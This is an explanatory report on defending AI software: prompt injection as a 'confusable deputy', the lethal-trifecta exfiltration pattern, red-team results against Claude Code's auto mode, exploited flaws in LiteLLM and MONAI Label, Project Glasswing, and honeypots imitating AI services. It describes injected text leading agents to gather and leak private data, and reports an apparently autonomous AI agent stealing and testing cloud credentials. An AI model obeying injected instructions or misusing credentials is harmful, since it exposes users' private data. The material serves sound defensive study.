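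Attackers also move fast after disclosure. Sysdig saw attempts on Langflow within a day of the March advisory. Many operators would not have patched by then, leaving monitoring as their only protection. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that an intruder on another Amazon decoy stole planted cloud credentials and tested them in under ten seconds. Amazon judged with moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous AI agent. No analyst reads an alarm that quickly, so Amazon wants software to respond to the most reliable alarms while people supervise the results.

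Blocking the addresses used for reconnaissance may not stop the attack that follows. More than half of the attempts to run code remotely that GreyNoise recorded in late 2025 came from addresses its sensors had never seen before, while reconnaissance relied more on familiar ones, according to Help Net Security's *Edge systems take the brunt of internet-wide exploitation attempts* (2026). Attackers seem to save new addresses for the attack itself, so a surge in reconnaissance may be more useful for identifying which product is in danger than for choosing which addresses to block.

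### Limiting damage first

Others think defenders can't count on finding the flaw or seeing the attack. For prompt injection, they base this view on how language models work.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with an older problem, SQL injection, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form field and the database runs them. Developers can stop this completely by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that it never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separate channel, so David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection.

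David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. A job applicant might hide an instruction in a CV telling a recruiter's AI system to approve the applicant for interview. Programmers can repair a confused deputy in conventional software, but he argues that a language model will always remain open to confusion. Its designers should assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can call, and they should restrict those tools with ordinary code outside the model. He favours a rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant that reads email from strangers would then have no access to privileged tools. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong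 choice.

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", offers a test that users can apply themselves. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of these abilities:

- access to private data;
- exposure to text or images that an attacker could have written;
- a way to send information to the outside world.

If an agent can read text from outsiders, access private data and send data out, an attacker can write text that tells it to collect the private data and send it out. The theft fails if the agent lacks any one of these abilities. GitHub's official tool connector had all three, because it could read public comments that anyone might have written, open private code, and publish changes that outsiders could see. Users can also create this combination by accident, because MCP encourages them to connect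 tools from different makers. Each tool may work as its maker intended, so no single maker can fix the problem.

Willison would usually start by blocking the route that attackers use to get private data out, because that reduces the system's usefulness least. In June 2026 he welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outgoing network requests. It relies on fixed rules instead of an AI system's judgement, which an attacker might also subvert. Malicious text can still distort ChatGPT's answer, but it is much harder for the attacker to get private data out.

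Willison distrusts products that promise to detect injections. He gives a failing grade to a filter that catches 95% of attacks, since attackers can keep rewording their text until something works. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. The Economist proposed that AI engineers copy Victorian bridge builders, who allowed for unreliable iron by building in extra strength. Willison rejected this because flaws in iron are accidental, while an attacker will deliberately look for the one attempt in a hundred that gets through.

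Anthropic has since produced a result that challenges Willison's view. Its coding assistant, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which software decides whether to allow the agent's actions, so the user does not have to approve each one. An outside firm made 720 injection attempts based on 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models. If that result holds up against attackers who study the system and adapt, detection can provide much of the protection that Willison expects from fixed limits. Willison said in August 2026 that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He also described an attack he doubts any version of auto mode could stop, in which a package includes instructions for the agent to run a malicious helper program.

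The case for relying on design is older for ordinary code flaws. CISA and the FBI's *Eliminating Directory Traversal Vulnerabilities in Software*, an alert from May 2024, concerns the class of flaw later found in MONAI Label. Specialists had called such flaws "unforgivable" as early as 2007, because programmers already knew how to avoid them. A server can give each uploaded file a random identifier and store the sender's filename in a database, so the sender's text never becomes part of a file's location. The agencies wrote that repeatedly finding and patching flaws that makers have understood for years is "not a lasting approach to security". Their remedy prevents flaws instead of limiting the damage, but it shares the premise that safety shouldn't depend on somebody finding each mistake.

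### Three readings of the MONAI Label attack

The MONAI Label flaw seems to be a clear case for searching first, provided somebody is also ready to release the fix. Cairn's agents found the flaw in minutes with a standard test, and anyone with a similar tool could have found it for the maintainers long before. But the finished fix waited more than a month for a release, so money for searching alone would have achieved little. The fix was modest. According to The Hacker News, it makes the server check that each upload stays inside the approved folders and reject names that are empty or begin with a dot.

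Those who would put monitoring first can point out that the agents were noisy. Before they reached MONAI Label, they had spent many hours attacking a database and guessing passwords, which almost any monitoring should have caught. However, those attempts hit other machines at two different universities, so a warning may have had to travel between institutions to protect the server that was compromised. Amazon found the campaign within days, because the attackers had left their own control server open, and got the flaw fixed. That took good intelligence work as well as luck, but it wasn't a success for monitoring by the victims.

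The case for limiting damage rests on how the university ran the server. Outsiders could reach it, and the account it ran under evidently had full control of the machine. The operator could have changed both without knowing that any flaw existed. Mynavi News reports that the maintainers now advise users to keep the server away from untrusted networks, switch on its login and run it under an account with few permissions. No fixed release existed when The Hacker News covered the attack, and the site gave much the same advice.

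Even with a restricted account, the attackers might still have run code under that account and copied any scans it could read. The maintainers also warned in their documentation against exposing the server to the internet, but the university's copy was exposed anyway. If operators have to choose safe settings themselves, some won't, just as some don't install patches.

### What each side accepts from the others

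Google's discovery of the SQLite flaw, its best example of finding a flaw first, began with watching for attacks. Its threat intelligence team had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unpublished flaw but couldn't identify it, and Big Sleep then located it. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, also watches for attacks by running real vulnerable machines as decoys, and he uses the attacks on them as evidence of exploitation.

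After studying attacks on AI systems, Amazon advised companies to go beyond decoys and alarms by listing their model servers and tool connectors, controlling who can log in, and giving each system as few permissions as possible, Infobae reported. GreyNoise considers it as important that its early warnings give defenders a reason to harden their systems as that they let them block attackers' addresses.

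David C wants developers to log the model's inputs and outputs, along with every tool call. An attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. He accepts measures that make injection harder, such as marking outside text as data, as long as nobody claims that they stop it. CISA and the FBI tell software makers to search for one type of flaw, path traversal, through formal testing.

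Limits can have flaws of their own, so containment may also depend on someone finding and fixing flaws. Anthropic had restricted the web addresses that its Claude assistant could visit, to stop attackers from making it send out private data inside an address. Ayush Paul found that a malicious website could still extract a user's name, home city and employer from the sequence of links Claude followed. Willison writes that Anthropic then removed Claude's ability to follow such links.

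The disagreement comes partly from what each party is able to do. A maker can repair its code, a large cloud provider can watch millions of machines, and an operator who can do neither can still restrict what a server may reach. Commercial interest also plays a part, because Anthropic sells the models that search for flaws, and GreyNoise and Amazon sell threat detection. Amazon's security service Continuum now combines all three approaches. According to Clubic's *AWS lâche les IA Mythos et GPT-6 Cyber sur les agents fantômes*, it finds flaws in code and tests repairs, and new functions that Amazon announced in December 2026 investigate attacks in progress and isolate the affected systems. A small open-source project or a university laboratory still has to decide where to start.

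### Five factual questions

The best order depends on facts that people can check, at least in part.

- Who finds flaws first? Searching deserves priority if defenders usually find the flaws that attackers would have used, and if makers release the repairs quickly. It deserves less if attackers find different flaws or if repairs sit unreleased.

- Can anyone see an attack on an unknown flaw? No signature exists for it, so a defender has to notice odd behaviour or catch the attack on a decoy. AI software makes this harder because it often runs new code in normal use.

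- Are early signals reliable enough to act on? Even if most surges of scanning come before a disclosure, defenders need to know how many false alarms they will face and how much time a true one gives them. An operator who shuts down a service for every false alarm will soon start ignoring them.

- Can an operator contain the damage without a patch and still have a useful product? Every restriction removes something that somebody wanted. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, says Lockdown Mode is not meant for everyone because it costs some functionality.

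- Who should hear of an attack, and how soon? A maker can't repair a flaw it hasn't heard of, and an operator can't easily protect a server without knowing which program is under attack. But a public warning that names the program also tells other attackers where to look while no fix exists.

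## Whether defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers use them

Searching for flaws before attackers find them is worthwhile if makers can repair most of them before an attack begins. VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws offers the broadest test of this. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) lists 884 flaws with first known attacks in 2025, of which 256 (28.96%) were attacked on or before the day of the CVE record. A later VulnCheck report adjusts the share to 28.93%. In the first half of 2026 it fell to 23.43%, or 116 of 495 flaws, according to Garrity. The share was 23.6% in 2024, so 2025 may have been a bad year.

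Defenders had plenty of time in most of the other cases. For 304 of the 495 flaws, the earliest known attack came more than a month after the CVE record, and for 55 of those, more than four years after. Attackers seem to be getting faster, since the median time from record to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. But the number of newly exploited flaws grew by only 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number of CVE records grew by 45%.

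### Why the publication date is a rough guide

VulnCheck uses the date of the CVE record as a proxy for when defenders learn of a flaw, although an advisory may have come out earlier. VulnCheck itself published the records for 81 of the 884 flaws. When an attack prompts someone to create the record, the attack comes first on this measure, even if people had discussed the flaw for years.

The proxy can also make defenders look better informed than they were. According to Tenable, which sells scanning tools, a flaw takes 15 days on average to appear in the US National Vulnerability Database, on which many such tools depend. An operator who waits for the scanner may therefore learn of a flaw two weeks late. An attack during those two weeks counts as an attack after disclosure, even though this operator had no warning.

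Unnoticed attacks are a bigger problem. An older analysis on Google Cloud notes that the date a flaw was first exploited often isn't published, and that attackers had probably exploited some flaws before the recorded date. If spies use a flaw for six months and investigators first see it in use a week after the advisory, the records will show an attack after disclosure. If nobody ever sees the flaw in use, it won't enter the catalogue.

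How soon defenders learn of an attack can depend on what the attackers want. In 2025, criminals broke into Oracle's E-Business Suite, a program that large companies use for accounts and orders, through flaws that had no patch. They were doing so by 9 August at the latest, and investigators found suspicious activity dating back to 10 July. The campaign became known in late September, when the criminals emailed executives at the victim companies to demand money, which a group that wanted only the data would have had no reason to do.

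Reporting habits distort the comparison between products too. Operating systems had the largest share of early attacks in VulnCheck's 2025 data. VulnCheck thinks this is likely because Microsoft, Apple and Google's Android team often announce known attacks in the same notice as the flaw. A small open-source project with no way to see attacks on its users can't do that, so attacks on its flaws will tend to look as if they started late.

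### Ninety zero-days and minus seven days

Google counts zero-days more strictly than VulnCheck. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 flaws disclosed in 2025 that attackers had used before a patch was publicly available, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. VulnCheck's 256 is much higher partly because it can include flaws that were patched before they were attacked, and partly because it covers many small products, including hundreds of website plugins. Google's count includes only attacks that someone detected and disclosed. Charrier and colleagues suspect that it misses many on firewalls and routers, where the usual monitoring software doesn't run.

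Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that the mean time to exploit a flaw was minus seven days in 2025. This time is measured from the patch's release, so a negative number means that attacks began, on average, before there was a patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

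Kutscher concludes from this that attackers routinely strike before the patch. That doesn't follow from the mean alone, because a few attacks that start long before a patch can pull the mean below zero. Suppose attackers start using nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it. The mean is (9 × 5 − 115) / 10, or minus seven days, although victims could have patched in time in nine of the ten cases.

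An earlier Mandiant study provides better evidence. Of 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023, attackers had used 97, or 70%, before a patch existed, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. The security firm Flashpoint found nearly the opposite. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports that Flashpoint classed more than 80% of exploited flaws over four years as n-days, meaning flaws that were already public when the attacks began.

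Much of this conflict arises because the studies cover different flaws. Mandiant's 2023 study included only flaws disclosed that year, so it left out older flaws that attackers first exploited in 2023. VulnCheck includes such flaws, which raises its median. The studies also use different end points. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measures how long a flaw takes to enter CISA's catalogue, which depends on the agency's speed as well as the attackers'. Its mean is more than five times its median, so a few slow cases dominate the mean there too.

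| Source | What it measures | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Newly exploited flaws of any age with attacks on or before the date of the CVE record | 256 of 884 |
| Garrity | Time from CVE record to known exploitation | Median 120 days |
| Charrier and colleagues | Flaws disclosed in 2025 that attackers used before a patch | 90 |
| Kutscher | Time from patch to first exploitation | Mean −7 days |
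| TechRadar | Flashpoint's time to exploit, from CISA's catalogue and its own data | Mean 44 days |
| Rapid7 | Time from publication to entry in CISA's catalogue | Median 5 days, mean 28.5 days |

VulnCheck's and Flashpoint's figures are useful to an operator deciding how fast to patch, because they include the old flaws that attackers still use. Mandiant's are more useful to an organisation that expects skilled intruders, because Mandiant investigates serious break-ins. None of them gives the share of all attacks that begin before disclosure, because undetected attacks can't be counted.

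### Exploited flaws in AI products

Of the 495 flaws first known to be attacked in early 2026, 28 were in AI products. VulnCheck counted 14 in all of 2025, so the rate has roughly quadrupled, though counts this small can also change with how analysts categorize products. AI remains a minor target. Infosecurity Magazine reports 163 flaws in content management systems, which run many websites, 68 in equipment at the edge of networks, and 44 in operating systems.

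The products come from most layers of a deployed assistant. They include the model server Ollama, the gateway LiteLLM, the agent frameworks Langflow, PraisonAI and OpenClaw, the automation program n8n, and MCPJam Inspector, a tool for testing connectors. VulnCheck saw attackers use 10 of the 28 flaws against its decoys. Intruders used two Langflow flaws to collect credentials, install cryptocurrency miners and try to reach other machines. CISA had listed neither flaw when Garrity published his figures in July. It listed a third Langflow flaw in August and the MONAI Label flaw in November, so the total for the year will be higher than 28.

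Garrity also charts how soon attacks followed the CVE record in ten product categories, with AI at the bottom. The chart seems to be ordered from the categories with the most early attacks to those with the fewest. Garrity names security tools, developer tools, device management and desktop programs as the categories that attackers reached fastest. If the chart is ordered that way, attackers mostly used AI flaws that were already public, and operators who patched promptly would have avoided many of the attacks.

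That is encouraging, but AI projects are also poorly equipped to notice early attacks. Amazon learned of the MONAI Label attack only because the attackers left their own server open. The sample has only 28 flaws, so a few similar attacks that nobody noticed would change the ranking.

### Ray and the flaw its makers disputed

Ray, a system for spreading AI work over many machines, is also among the 28 entries and has a longer history of attacks. By September 2023, attackers were taking over exposed Ray clusters in a campaign that Oligo disclosed in March 2024 and named ShadowRay. Ray's lack of a login was recorded as a CVE in November 2023, but Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a flaw because it expected operators to keep outsiders away from their clusters.

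Because of the dispute, operators had no patch to install, and some scanning tools did not report the flaw because its record was labeled "disputed". An operator who applied every update and acted on every scanner alert could still have lost control of the cluster to an attacker.

Nobody had to discover the flaw in Ray, because the missing login was a known design choice, although going by the CVE date, the attackers came first. Anyscale could have protected Ray's users by adding a login, but more searching for flaws would not have helped. Ray's developers added a login in late 2025 that operators could choose to switch on. Ray's place in the 2026 figures shows that attackers are still interested in it. That entry appears to be a different flaw from the one used in ShadowRay, since VulnCheck counts only flaws with no earlier evidence of attacks.

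### How many of Project Glasswing's findings makers have fixed

Project Glasswing is the largest public attempt to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 and gave companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Cisco access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws and write exploits for them. Anthropic itself also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic and six outside firms then checked 1,752 of these serious ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that they judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be as severe as the model had rated them.

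Fixes have come much more slowly. In May, Anthropic opened a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (Garrity, 2026) counted 27 patches for the ledger's 1,611 entries by 21 July. By then, 126 of the project's findings had CVE records. Later totals appear in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), and Anthropic's dashboard (2026), last updated on 2 November. *Project Glasswing* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) adds a count from June.

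| Date in 2026 | Total findings | Fixed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 23,019 | 75 of 530 serious flaws reported | The Indian Express |
| June | not given | 97 of 1,596 flaws reported | Cloud Security Alliance |
| 21 July | 23,019 | 27 of 1,611 ledger entries | Garrity |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 of 2,736 ledger entries | Garrity |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 of 7,349 ledger entries | VulnCheck |
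| 2 November | 37,966 | 629 of 5,087 flaws reported | Anthropic |

The July figure probably understates progress by then, because Anthropic did not update the ledger between May and early September. In November the ledger and the dashboard still disagreed. Garrity uses the ledger's 217 and calls the result "a staggering failure". Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which a maintainer released a fix after the report, even if the maintainer never replied. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that almost nothing was patched and that something about the data seemed "fishy".

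Dividing either number by 37,966 is unfair to the maintainers, who can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. Of the flaws Anthropic has reported, about 12% have a fix, up from 6% in June. But the backlog of reported flaws without a fix has roughly tripled since then, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

The project's output is somewhat larger when measured in CVE records. Anthropic's dashboard lists 230. Garrity also searched advisories and code changes, and he attributes 442 to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's records. He has found attacks on only two of them. One is a critical flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform, which VulnCheck has seen attackers try to exploit on its decoys.

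### Where a finding gets stuck

Most of the 37,966 findings have not reached a maintainer, because people have to check them first and a model can produce candidates faster than people can reproduce them. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through this route. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic says many others are confirmed flaws it has not yet had the capacity to report.

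Anthropic has tried to get around the queue by sending findings without an outside check, some of them at the maintainers' request. By November it had sent 3,225 this way. In October it also released a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their own code and sort through the results. This leaves the checking to maintainers, who have less time for it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 in his published results, he rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to decide on nine.

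Outside firms have confirmed 94.2% of findings, but curl's results look very different. The firms count a finding as valid if the bug is real, even when the maintainer would not fix it because the code is hard to reach or the danger is outside what the project promises to protect against. A maintainer deciding what to work on also needs to know whether the flaw matters. One project's reports can't establish an error rate for the whole programme, but they do show that the share of confirmed findings is a poor measure of how much work a report saves.

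Somebody then has to write the repair. In the early months, serious flaws found with Mythos took about two weeks to patch on average. That average can only cover flaws that maintainers had already patched, and in May they had patched 75 of the 530 reported. The difficult repairs were still to come. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

A finished fix doesn't protect anyone until the project releases it and operators install it. MONAI Label's maintainers took more than a month to release theirs. Anthropic counts fixes once they are released, and warns that users may not have installed them widely. Some maintainers release a fix without an advisory, so operators have no particular reason to install it quickly. Cloud Security Alliance cites a survey by Automox, which sells patching software, in which half of organisations either took five or more days to patch or could not say how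 long they took.

Disclosure rules deliberately add further delay. By convention, a finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. Anthropic therefore argues that published flaws lag behind what its models can find. That was a good reason for the low numbers in May, but by July more than 150 findings had passed their deadline without Anthropic publishing them, and the reason is weaker in November.

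Finding and fixing flaws goes faster when one organisation handles the whole process. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla knows its own code, decides which findings matter and sends updates directly to users. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla has argued AI could eventually end zero-days. That is conceivable for a browser with a large security team, but in a volunteer project whose users install updates by hand, the same model may only add to the list of unfixed flaws.

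Money could move some projects from the second group towards the first. TNW (2026) reported that in August Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, which will pay for patching as well as automated scanning. Anthropic has also said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patched software into use. Three months is too short to judge the fund, and model credits don't directly give a project another maintainer.

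### Whether defenders and attackers find the same flaws

Even a quick repair helps only if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw. Glasswing provides some evidence of how often separate searchers find the same flaw. By November, 1,654 of the 7,349 ledger entries, more than a fifth, were duplicates. Garrity had warned in September that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix it. If most of the duplicates arose that way, different searchers are finding many of the same flaws, and an attacker with a similar model could find them too. But some duplicates may be two Anthropic findings with the same cause, which would not be evidence that separate searchers find the same flaws.

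The two exploited flaws among Garrity's 442 do not show whether defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers use them. Attackers may have learned of those two from the published records, and they may have left most of the others alone because old flaws and weak passwords still work. A low rate of exploitation after a fix also does not show how much exploitation there would have been without one.

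There is even less evidence for AI software. Anthropic's published CVE records cover programs such as the office suite LibreOffice, the remote-desktop program FreeRDP and the encryption library wolfSSL, but no product on Garrity's list of exploited AI software. Some of those products may be among the projects whose names Anthropic still withholds. The records do include two path-traversal flaws in Joomla, a program for running websites, so the models can find the kind of flaw that Cairn's agents found in MONAI Label.

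### The records that would settle it

To judge whether defenders acted first, investigators would need to know when the first trace of an attack on each exploited flaw appears in old logs, when the maker learned of the flaw, when the first fixed release came out and how quickly operators installed it. Makers rarely publish when they learned of a flaw, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that open records usually lack the date of the first fixed release.

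Researchers could remotely measure how quickly users install updates for many AI products, because an internet-facing server typically reveals its software version on request. Weekly scans after each Langflow or Ollama release would show how long the old version stays in use. VulnCheck already looks for internet-facing machines that are still vulnerable to newly exploited flaws. The scans would miss servers on internal networks, but those are also harder for outsiders to attack.

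Anthropic's ledger could help show whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of a finding, and once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match. When investigators next catch an attack on an unpublished flaw, Anthropic could reveal whether the flaw was already in the ledger. The dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day an entry appeared, so outsiders would have to keep dated copies to confirm when it was added. If the flaws attackers use are often in the ledger but still unreviewed or unpatched, more reviewers and maintainers would prevent attacks. If they are seldom there, defenders are searching the wrong programs or missing flaws that attackers find, and faster repairs would do little to stop attacks on unpublished flaws.

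## How attacks on an unpublished flaw can be seen

Many security tools recognise an attack by comparing it with a description of earlier ones, such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. No such description exists for an unpublished flaw. But attackers still have to send something to the target, and whatever they run there starts a program, writes a file or opens a connection. Defenders can look for these traces on decoys and inside their own systems. They can also study the attackers, and sometimes find their tools and preparations before an attack.

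### Decoys that imitate AI services

A honeypot has no real users, so its operator doesn't have to distinguish attacks from legitimate use. But the honeypot must look real, which is difficult for an AI service because visitors expect a model to answer them. Running a model would cost money with every reply and give attackers a live system to manipulate.

InferD is the decoy system on which Hammouchi and Lenzini caught the credential-stealing program sent to LiteLLM. It imitates 14 services, including Ollama, vLLM, LiteLLM, Qdrant and the programming interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic, without running a model. For each request, InferD picks one of several prewritten replies (40 to 60 for a text completion) and changes details such as the request number, so repeated replies aren't identical. It then logs what a real server would have done, without doing it. The operating system also blocks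 new connections from InferD to other machines, so attackers can't use a bug in the decoy to reach them.

InferD also scans each request for things that don't belong there, such as program code, command-line symbols, an unexpected web address or a file path that leads out of its folder. These fixed rules about the form of the text work without any knowledge of the flaw, but they would miss an attack made up of ordinary-looking requests.

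The researchers ran InferD on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026. It recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. The first arrived within hours, although nobody had advertised the server. Most of the traffic was superficial, as 71% of the addresses sent only one request and 64% of all requests were only for the front page or the list of models. Many addresses belonged to well-known scanning services.

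Three addresses behaved differently, together sending 601 requests to the imitation of LiteLLM's feature for testing MCP connections, each containing an encoded program. The scan had no signature for this program, but it flagged all 601 requests on arrival because they contained a command, code and encoded text.

The decoded program was designed to collect cloud credentials. It would have searched the settings of every running process for about 80 named variables, read LiteLLM's configuration file, and recognised some two dozen kinds of key by their first characters. It would then have used the machine's cloud identity to get more credentials from password stores. A second version arrived three days later and could also collect credentials from Microsoft's cloud and from Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Of the three addresses, one belonged to a Tunisian mobile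 network and two to a cloud company in Germany, but all three identified their software with the same unusual text, so they probably used the same tool.

### Whether the LiteLLM weakness was already public

The weakness the program relied on was public before the deployment began, although the program itself may well have been new. Hammouchi and Lenzini call it novel and write that the pattern matched no single known CVE when they captured it. However, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) report in *Security Update*, a notice from LiteLLM's makers, that the firm OX Security published an advisory on 15 April about the way MCP software starts programs. They list LiteLLM's two connection-testing functions among those affected. An entry in GitLab's advisory database, *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), dated 25 April, covers those two functions specifically and gives version 1.83.7 as the fix.

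The CVE record followed on 8 May, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026). Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 8 June. InferD therefore recorded attacks on a flaw that already had an advisory and a fix. The 601 requests are still good evidence that a scan can catch an attack without a signature, because the scan's rules did not depend on the advisory.

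The decoy still depended on knowledge of the weakness in one respect, because attackers who looked for the connection-testing feature found the imitation that Hammouchi and Lenzini had built. Someone with an unpublished flaw in a feature that InferD lacks would get an error and might leave. The log would hold the exploit if their first request contained it, but if they first checked whether the feature existed, the log would hold only that check.

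### A slower and more lifelike decoy

An attacker can tell that InferD is a decoy by asking it a question with a checkable answer, or by noticing that it replies in milliseconds. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes a decoy called Ollure that addresses the timing problem. Like InferD, Ollure runs no model, but it imitates only Ollama and waits as long as a real server would before replying. If a visitor switches to a model that a real server would first have to load into memory, Ollure takes an extra 52 to 54 seconds to reply.

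Elzer and colleagues ran four copies for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. In each place, one copy gave fixed replies, and the other remembered what a visitor had done and adapted to it. The adaptive copies could also do simple sums and repeat a word on request. About 60% of requests to Ollama's main text-generation function were arithmetic questions, which visitors probably used to check that a model was really running.

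The four copies recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, and 79% of them were for information about the server or its models. The rest included attempts to read files through path traversal, to make the server fetch cloud credentials from internal addresses, and to hide cryptocurrency miners in model definitions. Some visitors tried to create models whose instructions contained a demand for a bitcoin donation. Others offered tools for reading and writing files to the supposed model, apparently to use it as an agent.

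Elzer and colleagues matched several of these attacks to published flaws and report none on an unpublished flaw. One attacker put CVE numbers in the names of the models it requested, although some of those numbers were unrelated or did not exist. But nobody can rule out that a log contains an attack on a flaw that is still unknown.

The stored requests may therefore be most useful later. Elzer and colleagues have published the requests they stored, with the senders' addresses disguised, so when Ollama's developers next disclose a flaw, anyone can search the summer's traffic for requests that match it. Bilge and Dumitras found the early attacks on Windows in much the same way. Such a search works only if the decoy keeps the whole request. InferD did not store the code that visitors sent to its imitation of Jupyter, a program for running code in a browser, so Hammouchi and Lenzini could not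 analyse it.

### Fake credentials

A honeytoken is a fake password or key planted for attackers to steal. No legitimate user has a reason to try it, so any use of it means that someone has taken it. Honeytokens are well suited to detecting attacks on unknown flaws because they work whichever flaw the attacker used to get in.

InferD offers honeytokens and checks every incoming request for them. Some of its replies contain a unique marker. If the marker came back in a later request, the visitor had probably passed the reply through a language model. In eight weeks, nobody used a honeytoken and no marker returned. The credential collector could not have taken any honeytokens, because InferD never ran it. Hammouchi and Lenzini conclude that they would have to leave fake keys where thieves already look for leaked ones.

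Honeytokens have worked where an attacker could reach them. On the Amazon decoy, an intruder tested the planted cloud credentials within ten seconds. An operator can also put a fake key next to the real ones on a real server, and a program that copies every key it finds will take it too. But the alarm comes only when the thief tries the fake key, and by then the thief may have used the real ones.

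### What to record inside a deployment

Decoys reveal only attacks on decoys. To see an attack on a real AI server, its operator needs records of what the server does.

Process records show which program started which other program, and with what instructions. The instructions matter as much as the name. LiteLLM's April fix limits which programs it may start for a tool connector, but Python is on the permitted list, and the credential collector ran in Python. A monitoring rule that checked only names would have let it through. (The fix also restricts the testing functions to administrators, which is the better protection here.)

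File and connection records are easier to judge, because a server in normal use writes to a few folders and contacts a few addresses, such as its model provider and the databases it searches. Tool-call records, which are particular to AI software, show which tools the model called, in what order and with what arguments. If an assistant that summarises incoming mail reads a password file and then opens a web page, a message may contain instructions hidden by an attacker.

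The systems that accept a credential can record who uses it and from where. A database administrator might notice the assistant's password being used from a machine other than the assistant's server. The theft of a key to a paid model may also show up on the bill. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* notes that gateways such as LiteLLM already track usage and cost, and that someone with stolen keys can run up unexpected charges. This signal takes little work to collect, but it appears only after the theft.

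Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) describes an October 2026 attack on the company that makes LiteLLM. Attackers used the accounts of three of its engineers to publish a malicious version of the program. The company found an unexpected user account with an innocent-looking name on its internal LiteLLM server, which anyone on the internet could reach. It suspects that the attackers got in through a recently patched flaw but has not confirmed this. Even without knowing about the flaw, operators can notice an account that no employee created. The attackers also deleted the records of how the malicious version was built, which limited the investigation, so operators should send copies of their records to a separate machine.

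### How to score a departure from normal

Anomaly detection needs a description of normal behaviour, called a baseline. An operator can calculate one from past records or write down what the server should do.

Spending is the simplest case. Suppose that an assistant costs $40 on an average weekday, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread around the average) of $5. A common score is the distance from the average, counted in standard deviations:

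> score = (today's cost − average cost) / standard deviation

If a thief uses the company's key and the cost rises to $70, the score is (70 − 40) / 5, or 6. If the thief adds only $4 a day, the score is 0.8, too low to distinguish from ordinary variation. Weekends need their own average, or a busy Monday will look suspicious after a quiet Sunday. Costs also tend to spike occasionally, so the operator should choose the alarm threshold by checking how many past normal days would have crossed it.

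For a sequence of tool calls, the score can be based on how rare each step is. Suppose that an assistant has read 1,000 emails and that its next step was always one of two tools, although it has four. To avoid giving the unused tools a probability of zero, the operator adds one to each count, which makes the total 1,004. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability, so rarer steps score higher:

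> score = −log₂(probability of this step)

| Next step after reading an email | Times in the baseline | Estimated probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search internal documents | 600 | 59.9% | 0.7 |
| Draft a reply | 400 | 39.9% | 1.3 |
| Open a web page | 0 | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| Run code | 0 | 0.1% | 10.0 |

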